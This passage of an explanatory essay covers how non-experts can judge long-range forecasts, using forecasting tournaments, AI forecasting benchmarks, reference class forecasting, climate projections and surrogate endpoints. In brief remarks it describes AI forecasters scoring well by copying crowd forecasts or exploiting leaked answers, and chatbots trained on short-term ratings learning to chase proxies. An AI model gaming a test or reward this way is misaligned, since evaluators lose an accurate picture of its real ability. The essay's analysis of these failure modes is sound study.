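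Where change did come quickly, both groups missed it. An AI system reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. The groups also underestimated progress on three standard tests of language models:

| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
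| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (comprehension of long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold level at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If these four questions were independent, the likelihood ratio would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on how fast AI improved, so anyone who expected rapid progress would have done well on the whole set. Experts did worse than superforecasters on climate technology, where progress was slower than either group had predicted. For example, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50.

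The institute then compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with the probabilities they gave to various catastrophes by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero. So an evaluator can't argue that the more accurate forecasters were either more or less worried about catastrophe.

Short-run accuracy may still help in judging long-run forecasts even if it is uncorrelated with the level of risk forecasters state. Suppose the true chance of some catastrophe is 5%. Forecasters who were accurate in the short run all say 5%, while half of the inaccurate ones say 1% and the other half say 9%. Accuracy carries over perfectly here, but its correlation with the stated risk is zero because the inaccurate forecasters err equally in both directions. The correlation would also be zero if the accurate forecasters' answers were scattered as widely as everyone else's, and then their short-run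 record would be no help in judging their long-run forecasts. Researchers would need the long-run outcomes to distinguish these cases.

Luck in the short-run scores also moves the observed correlation closer to zero. If only a quarter of the variation in those scores reflects lasting differences in skill, the observed correlation will be half the true one (√0.25 = 0.5). With 38 questions, many about related events, luck probably accounts for much of the variation.

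Near-term questions may also have been unable to settle the participants' disagreement. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that people most worried about AI made especially extreme long-range forecasts but not especially extreme short-range ones. If two groups make similar forecasts for the next three years, the outcomes can't show which group is right about 2100. Four months of discussion didn't bring them much closer either. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look harder for evidence that supports their views when the outcome is too far off for them to be embarrassed by a wrong forecast.

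More questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts put it at 9%. The institute can then check whether people who were accurate over three years were also accurate over eight, but it will still be too early to check accuracy over 78 years.

### AI systems in forecasting contests

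AI forecasters have improved faster than the people who run forecasting contests expected. In February, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) launched FutureEval, a benchmark that compares AI models with the platform's users and with professional forecasters. The professionals were still ahead, and Metaculus projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027.

Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, reports that in July the scores of AI systems and skilled humans became too close to tell apart statistically on another benchmark, the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench. Hindustan Times reports that on 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth. The winning developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours on his system.

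Three of the top five places in a field of hundreds are hard to explain by luck. But the human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best, and *Tetlock Among the Machines* compares such wins to exhibition results. The questions in the cup also resolved within four months, and the scoring favoured entrants who were close to the right answer for longest. This rewards a system for reading the news quickly and continuously. Preseen's system, for example, read election results in Amharic from Ethiopian government documents and checked Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. Documents published this year don't offer that kind of help in forecasting the stock market in 2060.

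Other tests have similar horizons. For *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write 1,499 questions about politics, markets, court cases and other news, all due to resolve by the end of 2025. The models forecast from research that agents had gathered in late October, so the test covered only about ten weeks. More capable models did better. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a Brier score of 0.134, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.149, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.179. About 29% of the events happened, so someone who said 29% every time would have scored about 0.21.

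Accuracy depends on the kind of question as well as how far ahead it looks. Advice relies on conditional forecasts, such as what a saver will have in 2060 if she holds 80% in stocks. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, based on conversations with researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that the institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier and found them significantly worse at these than at ordinary ones. The researchers are now using Freeciv, a computer strategy game, because they can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes. Tests in the game may show whether a system confuses causes with coincidences, but they can't show how well it forecasts the real economy.

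Good track records have also been a poor guide to forecasts of AI progress. Astral Codex Ten notes that leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, famous open questions in mathematics, within the year. Some researchers see the errors as a single mistake that affected many related questions. Others suspect that the usual method, which starts from how often something happened in the past and adjusts slightly for present circumstances, fails when the past rate stops applying. The second explanation would be more worrying for long forecasts on any subject, because past rates have more time to change.

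### Testing on questions that have already resolved

Waiting even a few months is slow for a developer who wants to compare many versions of a system. The usual shortcut is *backtesting*, which means giving the system only information from before some past date and asking it about events that have happened since. Some forecasting companies backtest repeatedly to improve their systems. In principle, backtesting could also test long forecasts without a long wait.

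The choice of questions for a backtest can by itself give away the answers, as Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) show in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and a researcher used the question in a 2025 backtest. The Queen would have turned 100 in 2026, so a yes could not have been settled by the time of the test. A system that knew the test date could therefore work out that the answer was no. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published set, and at least 10% in another, needed no forecasting for reasons like this.

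Search engines leak later information in less obvious ways. When the researchers searched for "jan 6" and allowed only pages from before 2020, the top results were about American politics, although that association dates from the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. One result was misdated. Another was a correctly dated article about the Electoral College, which the search engine probably ranked highly because of what happened later. A filter for misdated pages would not remove articles like the second one.

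The model's training data may also run later than its developer reports. OpenAI gave October 2023 as GPT-4o's cutoff, and the model answered that it had no information about any meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that year. When the researchers told it that the cutoff was November, it correctly answered that the two presidents had met on 15 November. This may have been a guess, because newspapers in October had discussed a visit planned for November.

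AI systems can also score well by copying human forecasts. Many test questions come from prediction markets, where a system with internet access can look up the current forecast. It would then match the crowd without being able to forecast anything the crowd hadn't considered. Paleka and colleagues say such flaws make the published results hard to trust, but don't claim that the flaws explain those results. Live contests like the Metaculus Cup prevent leaked answers but not copying.

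Leakage gets harder to prevent as the horizon grows. A 25-year backtest today needs a system with no information about the world after 2001. Astral Codex Ten's dream experiment would use an AI with all knowledge of modern events removed. Developers could train a system only on old texts, but it would have much less to learn from than current systems, so its results might not apply to them. Researchers would also choose the questions knowing what had turned out to matter, so the questions could contain hints, as a question about a coronavirus pandemic would for a model from 2018.

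Training on past events also biases models towards short-range forecasting. A model that has already learned an election result can use it when practising forecasts of the primaries that came before. Developers can prevent this by training on events in the order they happened. But Paleka and colleagues point out that the model then practises only short-range forecasting, because it has always just learned the latest news before it makes its next forecast.

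### Tasks that are only hard to check now

Many tasks that seem hard to check now will be easier to check later. Nobody can tell whether a business plan is good on the day it is written, but six months later some of its predictions will have come true or failed. AI developers already receive complaints and follow-up questions from users weeks after a conversation. A chatbot could also end its advice by suggesting that the user come back in six weeks and say what worked. Developers would then get hindsight ratings based on real events, without needing a simulator.

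This is a good idea for a household budget, a job application or a piece of software, and it would have exposed the chatbot that sold the wrong television. Users who come back may differ from those who don't, and the developer would have to allow for that.

It helps much less with Caitlyn Yingling's retirement plan. After six weeks she could usefully report that her existing savings were still in the old fund. She could also report whether her investments had gone up. If share prices had risen by then, advice to hold 80% in stocks would earn better ratings than advice to hold 40%, regardless of which suited her. Training on those ratings could teach a chatbot to recommend whatever investments had recently done well.

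Training a chatbot on thousands of six-week outcomes may make it a better adviser in general, or at least teach it to recognise when it is unsure. This assumes that skill carries over from six weeks to 34 years, and nobody has tested an AI system over a period that long.

For some tasks, waiting never settles whether the answer was right. Specialists can argue for years about whether a research programme was well conceived, and a town that built a flood wall won't learn what would have happened without it. Even a precise forecast can remain unresolved. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, an AI system built by the company FutureSearch gave a 7% chance that the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. It gave sensible reasons, including that more than 200 viruses cause colds. Its answer also included the caveat that the country doesn't routinely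 count colds across the population, so even in 2040 it may be impossible to tell whether the rate has halved.

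## Comparing a forecast with how similar forecasts turned out

Someone who can't judge a forecast or find the forecaster's track record may still be able to find out how similar forecasts turned out. For example, a town council can ask how much other flood walls cost compared with their estimates, without understanding the engineer's estimate for its own.

*How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2013) retells the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's story about a school curriculum he helped to develop in Israel. The team members each wrote down how long they expected the work to take, and their answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. Then someone asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared from the same stage. He recalled that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He also thought this team was slightly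 below average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

The first answers came from an *inside view*, which is based on the details of the case. The expert's second answer came from an *outside view*, which is based only on how similar cases ended. He had known the relevant facts all along but didn't use them until a colleague asked. Anyone could have asked that question, though answering it took experience.

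### How the correction works

The formal version of the outside view is *reference class forecasting*. A *reference class* is a set of similar past cases whose outcomes are known. Suppose engineers tell a town that a flood wall will cost $50 million, give or take $5 million. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

1. Choose the class. The council finds ten completed flood walls of similar size.
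2. Get the distribution of errors. For each wall, the council divides the final cost by the estimate. From lowest to highest, the results are 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.5, 1.8 and 2.4.
3. Place the new case. The council has no reason to think its engineers are better or worse than the others, so it treats their estimate as typical. The midpoint of the list is 1.25, which makes the corrected estimate $62.5 million.
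4. Adjust the budget to the acceptable risk. A budget of $62.5 million has about an even chance of being too small. Eight of the ten walls cost no more than 1.5 times their estimates, so a budget of $75 million would cut that chance to about 20%.

The correction raises the estimate and widens the range from $45–55 million to $45–120 million. If the wall would prevent $72 million of damage, it would save more than it costs anywhere in the engineers' range. But three of the ten past walls overran by so much that a similar overrun here would make this wall cost more than it saves.

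*Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) reports that planners of rail projects would have to add 40% to a conventional cost estimate to bring the risk of an overrun down to 50%, and 68% to bring it down to 10%. For a £4 billion railway, that means an extra £1.6 billion or £2.7 billion.

### Predicted and actual traffic

In a study first published in 2005, Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl examined 210 transport projects completed in 14 countries between 1969 and 1998. They compared each project's first-year traffic with the forecast that decision-makers had when they approved the project.

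| | Rail (25 projects) | Road (183 projects) |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference between actual and forecast traffic | −51.4% | +9.5% |
| Traffic more than 20% below forecast | 84% of projects | 21% of projects |
| Traffic more than 20% above forecast | None | 28% of projects |

The rail figures leave out two unusual German projects. With those included, average traffic was 39.5% below forecast. The forecast for Bangkok's Skytrain was 2.5 times the actual traffic, and its platforms ended up too long for its trains.

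Based on these figures, a resident who hears that a new railway will carry 100,000 passengers a day should expect about half that. Road forecasts need little correction on average, but half of them were wrong by more than 20%, so she should allow for a wide range of traffic levels.

Ordinary uncertainty should produce errors in both directions, as it did for roads, but the rail errors were too one-sided to be explained that way. Flyvbjerg and colleagues collected explanations from project managers and other researchers, and deliberately slanted forecasts were one of the two most common for rail. Rail promoters often compete for public money, and a high forecast helps them win it. The explanations people gave may be incomplete, but a non-expert can correct for the error without knowing its cause.

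A non-expert who makes this comparison needs to check that the average error of similar forecasts hasn't changed. Road traffic in Denmark fell after the oil crises of the 1970s, and forecasters assumed the change would last. Traffic then recovered, and in about a decade the average error of Danish road forecasts grew from 3% to 55%.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues found no improvement in accuracy over the 30 years they studied, but later road forecasts seem to have been better. *How reliable are traffic forecasts?* (McCahill, 2019) describes a study of 1,291 road projects, 90% of which opened in 2003 or later. The average error was about 17%, compared with about 28% in the 1990s. Traffic on these roads was about 6% below forecast on average, partly because of high unemployment after the 2008 recession. A planner who had raised every forecast by 9.5% to correct for the older underestimates would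 therefore have increased the average error.

### Whether the corrections helped

In 2003 the British government required reference class forecasting for its larger projects, including transport projects costing more than £5 million. The American Planning Association endorsed the method in 2005. *The Oxford Olympics Study 2016* (2016) lists the Netherlands, Hong Kong, Denmark and Switzerland among other places that have used it.

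Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, found that the average cost overrun on British projects fell from 38% before the change to 5% afterwards. The two groups weren't closely matched, because the earlier one contained 50 large public projects in general and the later one 39 transport projects. Larger budgets are also harder to exceed, so smaller overruns don't show that projects cost less.

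A more informative test is whether projects stayed within budget as often as planners intended. Britain aimed for 50% and achieved 62%, a difference that could be due to chance with only 39 projects. The United States, which used other methods, aimed for 70% but achieved 53% across 68 projects. The British forecasts were therefore better calibrated, but they were a poor guide to any single project because final costs ranged from 58% under budget to 176% over. Park left out cancelled projects and any cost increases that came before the design was complete.

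Other evaluations reached different conclusions. Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues reviewed 61 articles in *Reference class forecasting* and found generally positive but mixed results. Corrections improved early cost estimates for 420 public buildings in Turkey, though other methods did better once the designs were finished. In Iceland, road forecasts were already accurate enough to need little correction. A study of 57 hydropower projects found that the method would have prevented some bad investments but also ruled out some good ones. *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation* found that the correction did not improve the estimate for Denmark's Signalling Programme.

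People can also get around a correction they expect. If officials add 40% to every estimate, a sponsor who wants an official figure of £100 million can submit £71 million. Kahneman told Park that the method can reduce deliberate distortion as well as honest optimism, provided an independent agency checks the figures. Flyvbjerg was more doubtful. Park agrees with Kahneman about the British results, but past errors become a less reliable guide once forecasters allow for the correction.

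### Climate projections

Some long-range forecasts have done well. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues compared 17 projections of average global temperature, published between 1970 and 2001, with the temperatures measured after each was published, up to 2017 at the latest. Ten were consistent with the measurements, four predicted too much warming and three too little.

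This comparison tests two forecasts at once. A climate model estimates how much the Earth will warm *if* greenhouse gases increase by a given amount. The scientist who runs it must also assume how much they will increase, which depends on politics and the economy. Hausfather and colleagues separated the two by comparing warming with the change in *forcing*, the extra heating from greenhouse gases and other human influences, measured in watts per square metre. For both the model and the real world, they calculated

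3.7 × warming / change in forcing,

where 3.7 is the forcing from doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. If the temperature rises by 0.8°C while forcing rises by 1.6 watts, the result is 1.85°C per doubling. On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations.

The best-known case is a 1988 projection by James Hansen and colleagues at NASA. Their middle scenario overestimated later warming by about 54%, but it also assumed that forcing would grow 27% faster than it did. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 gives about 1.21, so the model overestimated the warming per unit of forcing by only about a fifth, which is within the margin of uncertainty.

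A correction like this could excuse any failed forecast. Hausfather and colleagues limited that risk by including only projections that had stated their assumptions about future carbon dioxide. The correction could also count against a model. A 1970 projection by J. M. Mitchell matched the observed temperatures but failed the second test, because two errors had roughly cancelled out. Like several models of its time, it left out the slow uptake of heat by the oceans, which made it too sensitive, and greenhouse gases other than carbon dioxide, which made its forcing too low.

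The 17 projections all concern the same planet over overlapping decades, and some came from the same model, so they are much weaker evidence than 17 independent successes. They still did much better than a forecast of no change. Extending the recent trend would not have helped the earliest modellers, because scientists in 1970 thought the world had been cooling for decades.

A non-expert can therefore put some trust in a new projection of average global temperature for a given level of emissions. She can't judge from this record how well models predict rainfall in one river basin. Most of the projections overestimated future carbon dioxide, so she should be more cautious about forecasts of emissions.

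### Why most old forecasts can't be scored

Global temperature forecasts are unusually easy to check because the models produced numbers and scientists have measured temperature continuously. Open Philanthropy looked for a general record of forecasts made at least ten years ahead and concluded that it could learn very little from past exercises. Many of the forecasts were too vague to score, like the 1964 prediction of "reliable weather forecasts", and the records needed to check even some of the precise ones were missing or inconsistent.

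Forecasters also rarely said how sure they were, so nobody can check their calibration. Those who did usually used words instead of numbers, and people can read the same words differently. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, American military chiefs gave the plan a "fair chance" of success. The man who wrote the phrase later said he had meant odds of three to one against, but President Kennedy seems to have read it as much more encouraging.

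Even a systematic attempt to score old forecasts can go wrong. In a study commissioned by Open Philanthropy, researchers treated each of several hundred forecasts as a prediction of when something would first happen. A 1975 forecast correctly described the deep-space antennas that would be in use in 1985, but the researchers marked it wrong by 13 years because the antennas were already in place in 1972. A non-expert who reads that 60% of a set of old forecasts came true would need to know what counted as true and who picked the forecasts, since people who argue about long-range forecasting often choose either famous successes or famous failures.

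Forecasters can avoid some of these problems by naming a judge in advance. One question on Metaculus asked whether a disputed nuclear technology would be convincingly shown to work by the end of 2018. It named two people to decide, and a panel of three physicists in case the two disagreed.

### Who chooses the class

A non-expert who uses this method still depends on someone's judgment about which past cases are similar, and that choice can determine the answer. If a planner pooled the rail and road projects in the table above, average traffic would be about 2% above forecast, and a rail forecast would seem to need no correction. Among the rail projects alone, average traffic was 51% below forecast.

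Anyone can see that railways differ from roads, but finer distinctions take more knowledge. Cantarelli and colleagues describe a study of 52 projects in which matching projects on more features made the forecasts more accurate but the results less reliable, because there were fewer cases to compare. An interested party can also choose the comparison that favours its side.

An evaluator who is unsure which class of similar forecasts to use can often solve the problem by trying several reasonable ones. For example, a planned railway tunnel could count as a rail project or as a tunnel. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) reports average cost overruns of 45% for rail and 34% for bridges and tunnels. Either way, a conventional budget for the tunnel is probably too low. If the classes had led to opposite conclusions, the evaluator would have needed expert help to settle the question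 with this method.

A reference class is harder to find for something unprecedented. Nobody has built a commercial fusion power plant, so some researchers would compare one with other projects of similar novelty and complexity. *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018) argues that the method doesn't apply to nuclear plants with radically different designs. A layperson has no good way to decide between these views, because she can't tell how complex a fusion plant is.

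Fewer things are unprecedented than their promoters claim. A city's first underground railway is new to the city, but many other cities have built one. Flyvbjerg and colleagues expect comparison with similar past projects to help most in such cases, because local planners have no experience of their own to restrain their optimism. They concede that this method can miss outcomes more extreme than any in the past. Forecasters who relied on past rates have repeatedly underestimated AI progress for a similar reason.

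When no past event is similar, an evaluator can still look for similar forecasts. If she is judging the first cost estimate for a new kind of power plant, she can check how far first estimates for other new kinds of plant were from the actual costs. Those errors can show how much to widen the range around the estimate, though not what this plant will cost.

The longer the period a forecast covers, the fewer past cases there are to compare it with, even when the subject is familiar. Caitlyn Yingling could check how savers with 80% in stocks did over earlier 34-year periods, but a century of American market history contains only two that don't overlap. Other countries' markets would add cases, though many of those markets fell in the same crashes.

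## Early results used in place of the final outcome

An evaluator who has too few similar cases can still look at early results from the new case. Doctors can see whether a tumour is shrinking long before they know how long the patient will live, and schools test pupils long before they earn a salary. A *proxy*, which doctors call a *surrogate endpoint*, is something that can be measured within the evaluation window and used in place of the later outcome. Non-experts can often read a proxy without help, but it can mislead them even if it has predicted the outcome well in the past.

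### What makes a proxy valid

A falling temperature usually means a patient is getting over an infection. But aspirin lowers the temperature without curing the infection, so temperature is a poor way to judge whether aspirin works as a cure.

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice stated a condition that rules out such cases. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, build on it. Let *W* record whether someone received the treatment, *S* the early result and *Y* the final outcome. The proxy is valid if

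P(*Y* | *S*, *W*) = P(*Y* | *S*).

The condition is that once we know a person's early result, learning whether she received the treatment doesn't help us predict her final outcome. Temperature doesn't meet this condition when the treatment is aspirin. If two patients' temperatures are back to normal, the one who took aspirin is more likely to still be infected. Athey and colleagues apply the condition to people who were alike before the treatment, for example in age and past earnings.

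The condition fails if the treatment affects the outcome by a route that bypasses the proxy. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that it can fail even without such a route, if something unmeasured influences both the early and the final result. Suppose careful people save more in their first year at work and keep saving for decades. An employer who enrols everyone in a savings plan will raise first-year saving without making careless workers careful. If he predicts his workers' retirement savings from the records of people who chose to save, he will overestimate them.

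Kallus and Mao (2020), in *On the role of surrogates in the efficient estimation of treatment effects*, write that strong conditions of this kind "almost always fail in practice". An evaluator therefore also needs to know how large the resulting error is likely to be.

### The surrogate index

Athey and colleagues combine a new experiment with older records. The records must show both early and final results, but they don't have to include anyone who received the new treatment, so the method can be tried on advice as new as a chatbot's. It has three steps:

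1. Use the older records to work out the average final outcome for people with each early result. This prediction is the *surrogate index*.
2. In the new experiment, give each person the prediction that matches her early result.
3. Subtract the average prediction for untreated people from the average for treated people.

Suppose an adviser helps unemployed people look for work. The early result is whether they have a job after one year, and the final outcome is whether they are in steady work after ten. In older records, 60% of people who had a job after one year were in steady work after ten, compared with 20% of the others. In a new experiment, the advice raises the share of people with a job after one year from 40% to 70%.

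| | Without the advice | With the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Good early result | 40% | 70% |
| Predicted success | 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 20% = 36% | 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20% = 48% |
| Actual success if the advice also does hidden harm | 36% | 33% |

The predicted gain is 12 percentage points. The last row shows a hypothetical case in which the adviser gets people into work quickly by talking them out of training, which lowers everyone's chance of steady work by 15 points. The true effect is then −3 points, so the advice leaves people worse off. Prentice's condition fails because, among people with a job after one year, only 45% of those who got the advice go on to succeed, compared with 60% of those who didn't. Nobody can observe this difference until year ten.

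The prediction is correct if three assumptions hold:

- The people who received the advice were otherwise comparable to those who didn't. Assigning the advice at random takes care of this.
- The early result satisfies Prentice's condition.
- An early result means the same for the final outcome in the new experiment as it did in the older records. Athey and colleagues call this *comparability*.

A proof shows that the older records and the new early results alone are not enough to test these assumptions jointly. The evaluator has to argue for them from knowledge of the subject, which a non-expert usually lacks.

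### A test with nine years of results

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-assistance programme for welfare recipients in California in the 1980s. In Riverside County, researchers had randomly assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a comparison group. Over the next nine years, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. Athey and colleagues set that figure aside and tried to predict it from the early results. They estimated the link between early and later results using data on 13,725 people at three other Californian sites.

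| Early results used | Average effect on employment so far | Effect predicted by the surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 9 months | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 18 months | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 3 years | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

Staff in Riverside encouraged people to take any job they could find. This raised employment quickly, but the advantage shrank over time. Anyone who judged the programme by its first 18 months would have thought it almost twice as effective as it was. The surrogate index corrected for this because the older records showed how much of an early difference in employment usually lasts.

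The first 18 months are also a sixth of the nine years, so part of the final outcome was already known by then. Athey and colleagues could tell that 18 months were enough only because they had the nine-year outcome to compare with. An evaluator who stopped after three months would have predicted a gain of 1.1 points and might have closed a programme that worked.

The full results also made it possible to check the assumptions. Prentice's condition seemed to hold after 18 months, but comparability did not. Over the nine years, the employment rate in Riverside was about one percentage point lower than it was elsewhere among people with the same early results. The prediction was still good, probably because most of that difference was the same for treated and untreated people and so canceled out when one group's result was subtracted from the other's.

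Without Prentice's condition, the same 18 months of data are compatible with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points, so the early results alone couldn't show that the programme helped anyone.

Technology companies routinely use proxies. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of industry practice, defines a "short-run" effect as the effect after seven days or the length of a typical experiment. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) examined the method at Netflix and concluded that running more and shorter experiments was probably worth the loss in reliability. A company that runs hundreds of experiments can accept some wrong decisions if most are right, but a saver has less reason to accept that trade because she has only one retirement.

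Athey and colleagues would like researchers to build a public library of proxies that have matched long-run results in several studies. A non-expert could then look up a proxy's record without judging the assumptions herself. She would still have to decide whether her case resembles the ones in the library.

### Proxies in medicine

Medicine has long used proxies, and one of the best-known failures involved heart drugs. People who have frequent irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so doctors in the 1980s prescribed drugs that suppress these heartbeats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether this saved lives. Researchers first gave patients the drugs and kept only those whose irregular heartbeats the drugs suppressed. They then randomly assigned these patients to a drug or a placebo.

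Echt and colleagues reported the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, in 1991. After ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo (3.5%). Most of the extra deaths came from heart rhythm disturbances, so the drugs probably caused fatal disturbances while suppressing the harmless-looking ones doctors were counting.

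The proxy had improved in every patient before the random assignment. A patient who compared her heart tracings from before and after she took the drug would have had good reason to trust it, and so would her doctor. Experts made this error too, since cardiologists had chosen the proxy.

With cancer drugs, a more common problem is that a proxy improves but nobody can show that patients live longer. Regulators often approve these drugs because they shrink tumours or delay their growth. *Cancer Drugs Approved on the Basis of a Surrogate End Point and Subsequent Overall Survival* (Kim and Prasad, 2015) followed 36 such approvals by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) between 2008 and 2012. After a median of 4.4 years, five of the drugs had been shown to lengthen survival, 18 had failed to do so, and the effect of the other 13 on survival was still unknown.

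The FDA also has an *accelerated approval* programme, which lets a company sell a drug based on a proxy while it runs further trials. In *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (2024), Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff examined 46 cancer approvals from 2013 to 2017 that had at least five years of follow-up. Further trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for 20 of the 46 (43%).

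The other drugs may still be useful. Some trials are too small to detect a modest gain in survival. Patients in the comparison group may also take the new drug once their cancer grows, which makes the two groups' survival more alike. But a patient who hears that a drug shrinks tumours shouldn't assume that researchers have shown it will help her live longer.

### Near-term questions about a distant forecast

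Events before 2100 can make a forecast for that year more or less likely to come true. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend using groups of early indicators that are each closely related to the long-run outcome but only weakly related to one another. Five indicators that always rise and fall together provide little more information than one.

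Good indicators are hard to find when there are no older records to learn from. In *Conditional Trees*, a Forecasting Research Institute study, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and related risks and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each person first estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as a fall in the population to below 5,000. The interviewer then asked for events that had at least a 10% chance of happening by some earlier date and would change that estimate a lot.

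The answers form a *conditional tree*. Each event splits the future into a branch where it happens and a branch where it doesn't, and the forecaster gives a new estimate for each branch. Question writers turned the answers into 75 questions precise enough to resolve. After a quick screening, eight superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each of the most promising ones.

To compare questions, McCaslin and colleagues measured how much of a forecaster's uncertainty she expects the answer to remove. For a forecast with probability *p*, the uncertainty is

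H(*p*) = −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*),

which is highest at 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. If *U* is the distant outcome and *c* the near-term event, the question's informativeness is

1 − [P(*c*) H(P(*U* | *c*)) + P(not *c*) H(P(*U* | not *c*))] / H(P(*U*)).

Suppose a hydrologist gives a town a 20% chance of flooding within twenty years. She thinks there is a 25% chance that next year's inspection will find the dam upstream unsafe. If it does, she will raise her forecast to 50%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 10%. On average, the inspection would remove about 17% of her uncertainty. A more dramatic warning sign that would raise her forecast to 90% would be a poorer indicator if it had only a 0.5% chance of appearing, because it would remove only about 1% of her uncertainty on average.

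The researchers compared 13 questions from the interviews with ten popular questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten popular ones. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.025). The gap was similar for questions that resolve between 2040 and 2070, but that gap could have been due to chance.

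| Question | Average share of uncertainty removed |
|---|---|
| By 2050, will AI cause more than a million deaths, followed by an ineffective response? | 6.34% |
| By 2030, will AI systems shut many people out of their bank accounts, elections or other basic services? | 3.55% |
| By mid-2027, will OpenAI announce that it has solved the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence? (the best of the popular questions) | 0.28% |
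| By 2030, will an AI pass a well-known version of the Turing test? (popular) | 0.27% |

Even the best question for 2030 would leave these forecasters with more than 96% of their uncertainty. Its score also depended heavily on one person, who gave the event a 0.5% chance but would have raised her estimate of the chance of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if the event happened. The question removed 25% of her uncertainty but only about 0.5% of the others' on average.

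The 11 experts who rated questions found those that resolve later much more informative. Questions resolving between 2040 and 2070 removed 5.9% of the experts' uncertainty on average, compared with 0.6% for those resolving by 2030. The most informative answers will therefore arrive too late for anyone who must decide soon.

The two groups also disagreed about which questions mattered. The most informative question for the experts was whether the world would still lack a capable and well-aligned general AI system in 2070. It removed 14.7% of their uncertainty but only 0.4% of the superforecasters'. A lay evaluator who wants to know which early signs to watch may therefore have to decide again which group to trust.

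A high score means that forecasters *expect* to change their minds, but the event may not actually predict the outcome. Before CAST, doctors would probably have called the suppression of irregular heartbeats highly informative. Many participants also struggled at first to give logically consistent conditional forecasts. McCaslin and colleagues suggest surveying the forecasters again once the 2030 questions resolve, to see whether they change their estimates as they said they would. That would test whether they can predict their own opinions, but not whether those opinions are accurate.

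The interviews could still help someone who has to judge a forecaster. A town council can ask its hydrologist what she expects in the next three years and which results would change her mind. If she can't name any, the council knows that waiting three years won't help it judge her forecast.

### When the adviser is rewarded for the proxy

In the examples so far, the people who produced the early results had no reason to distort them. An adviser has a reason if he knows the proxy and earns more when it improves. Suppose the employment adviser gets a bonus for each client who has a job after one year, so he persuades friendly firms to give 30 in every 100 clients a short contract that doesn't improve their prospects.

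The share of good early results rises from 40% to 70% as before, and the surrogate index still predicts a gain of 12 points. But the extra 30 clients have the same 20% chance of steady work as they had without a contract, so the true gain is zero. Among all clients with a job after one year, the success rate falls from 60% to

(40 × 60% + 30 × 20%) / 70 ≈ 43%.

The older records were accurate, but they came from a time when nobody was paid to produce first-year jobs. The bonus made first-year jobs an unreliable predictor of the final outcome.

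Athey and colleagues give a similar example from advertising. If past advertisements were informative, people who clicked on them were more likely to buy, so clicks predicted sales. But a misleading headline can attract many clicks from people who have no interest in the product. The same problem can arise when developers train a chatbot on ratings that people give straight after a conversation, or when a university uses students' ratings of teachers to decide promotions.

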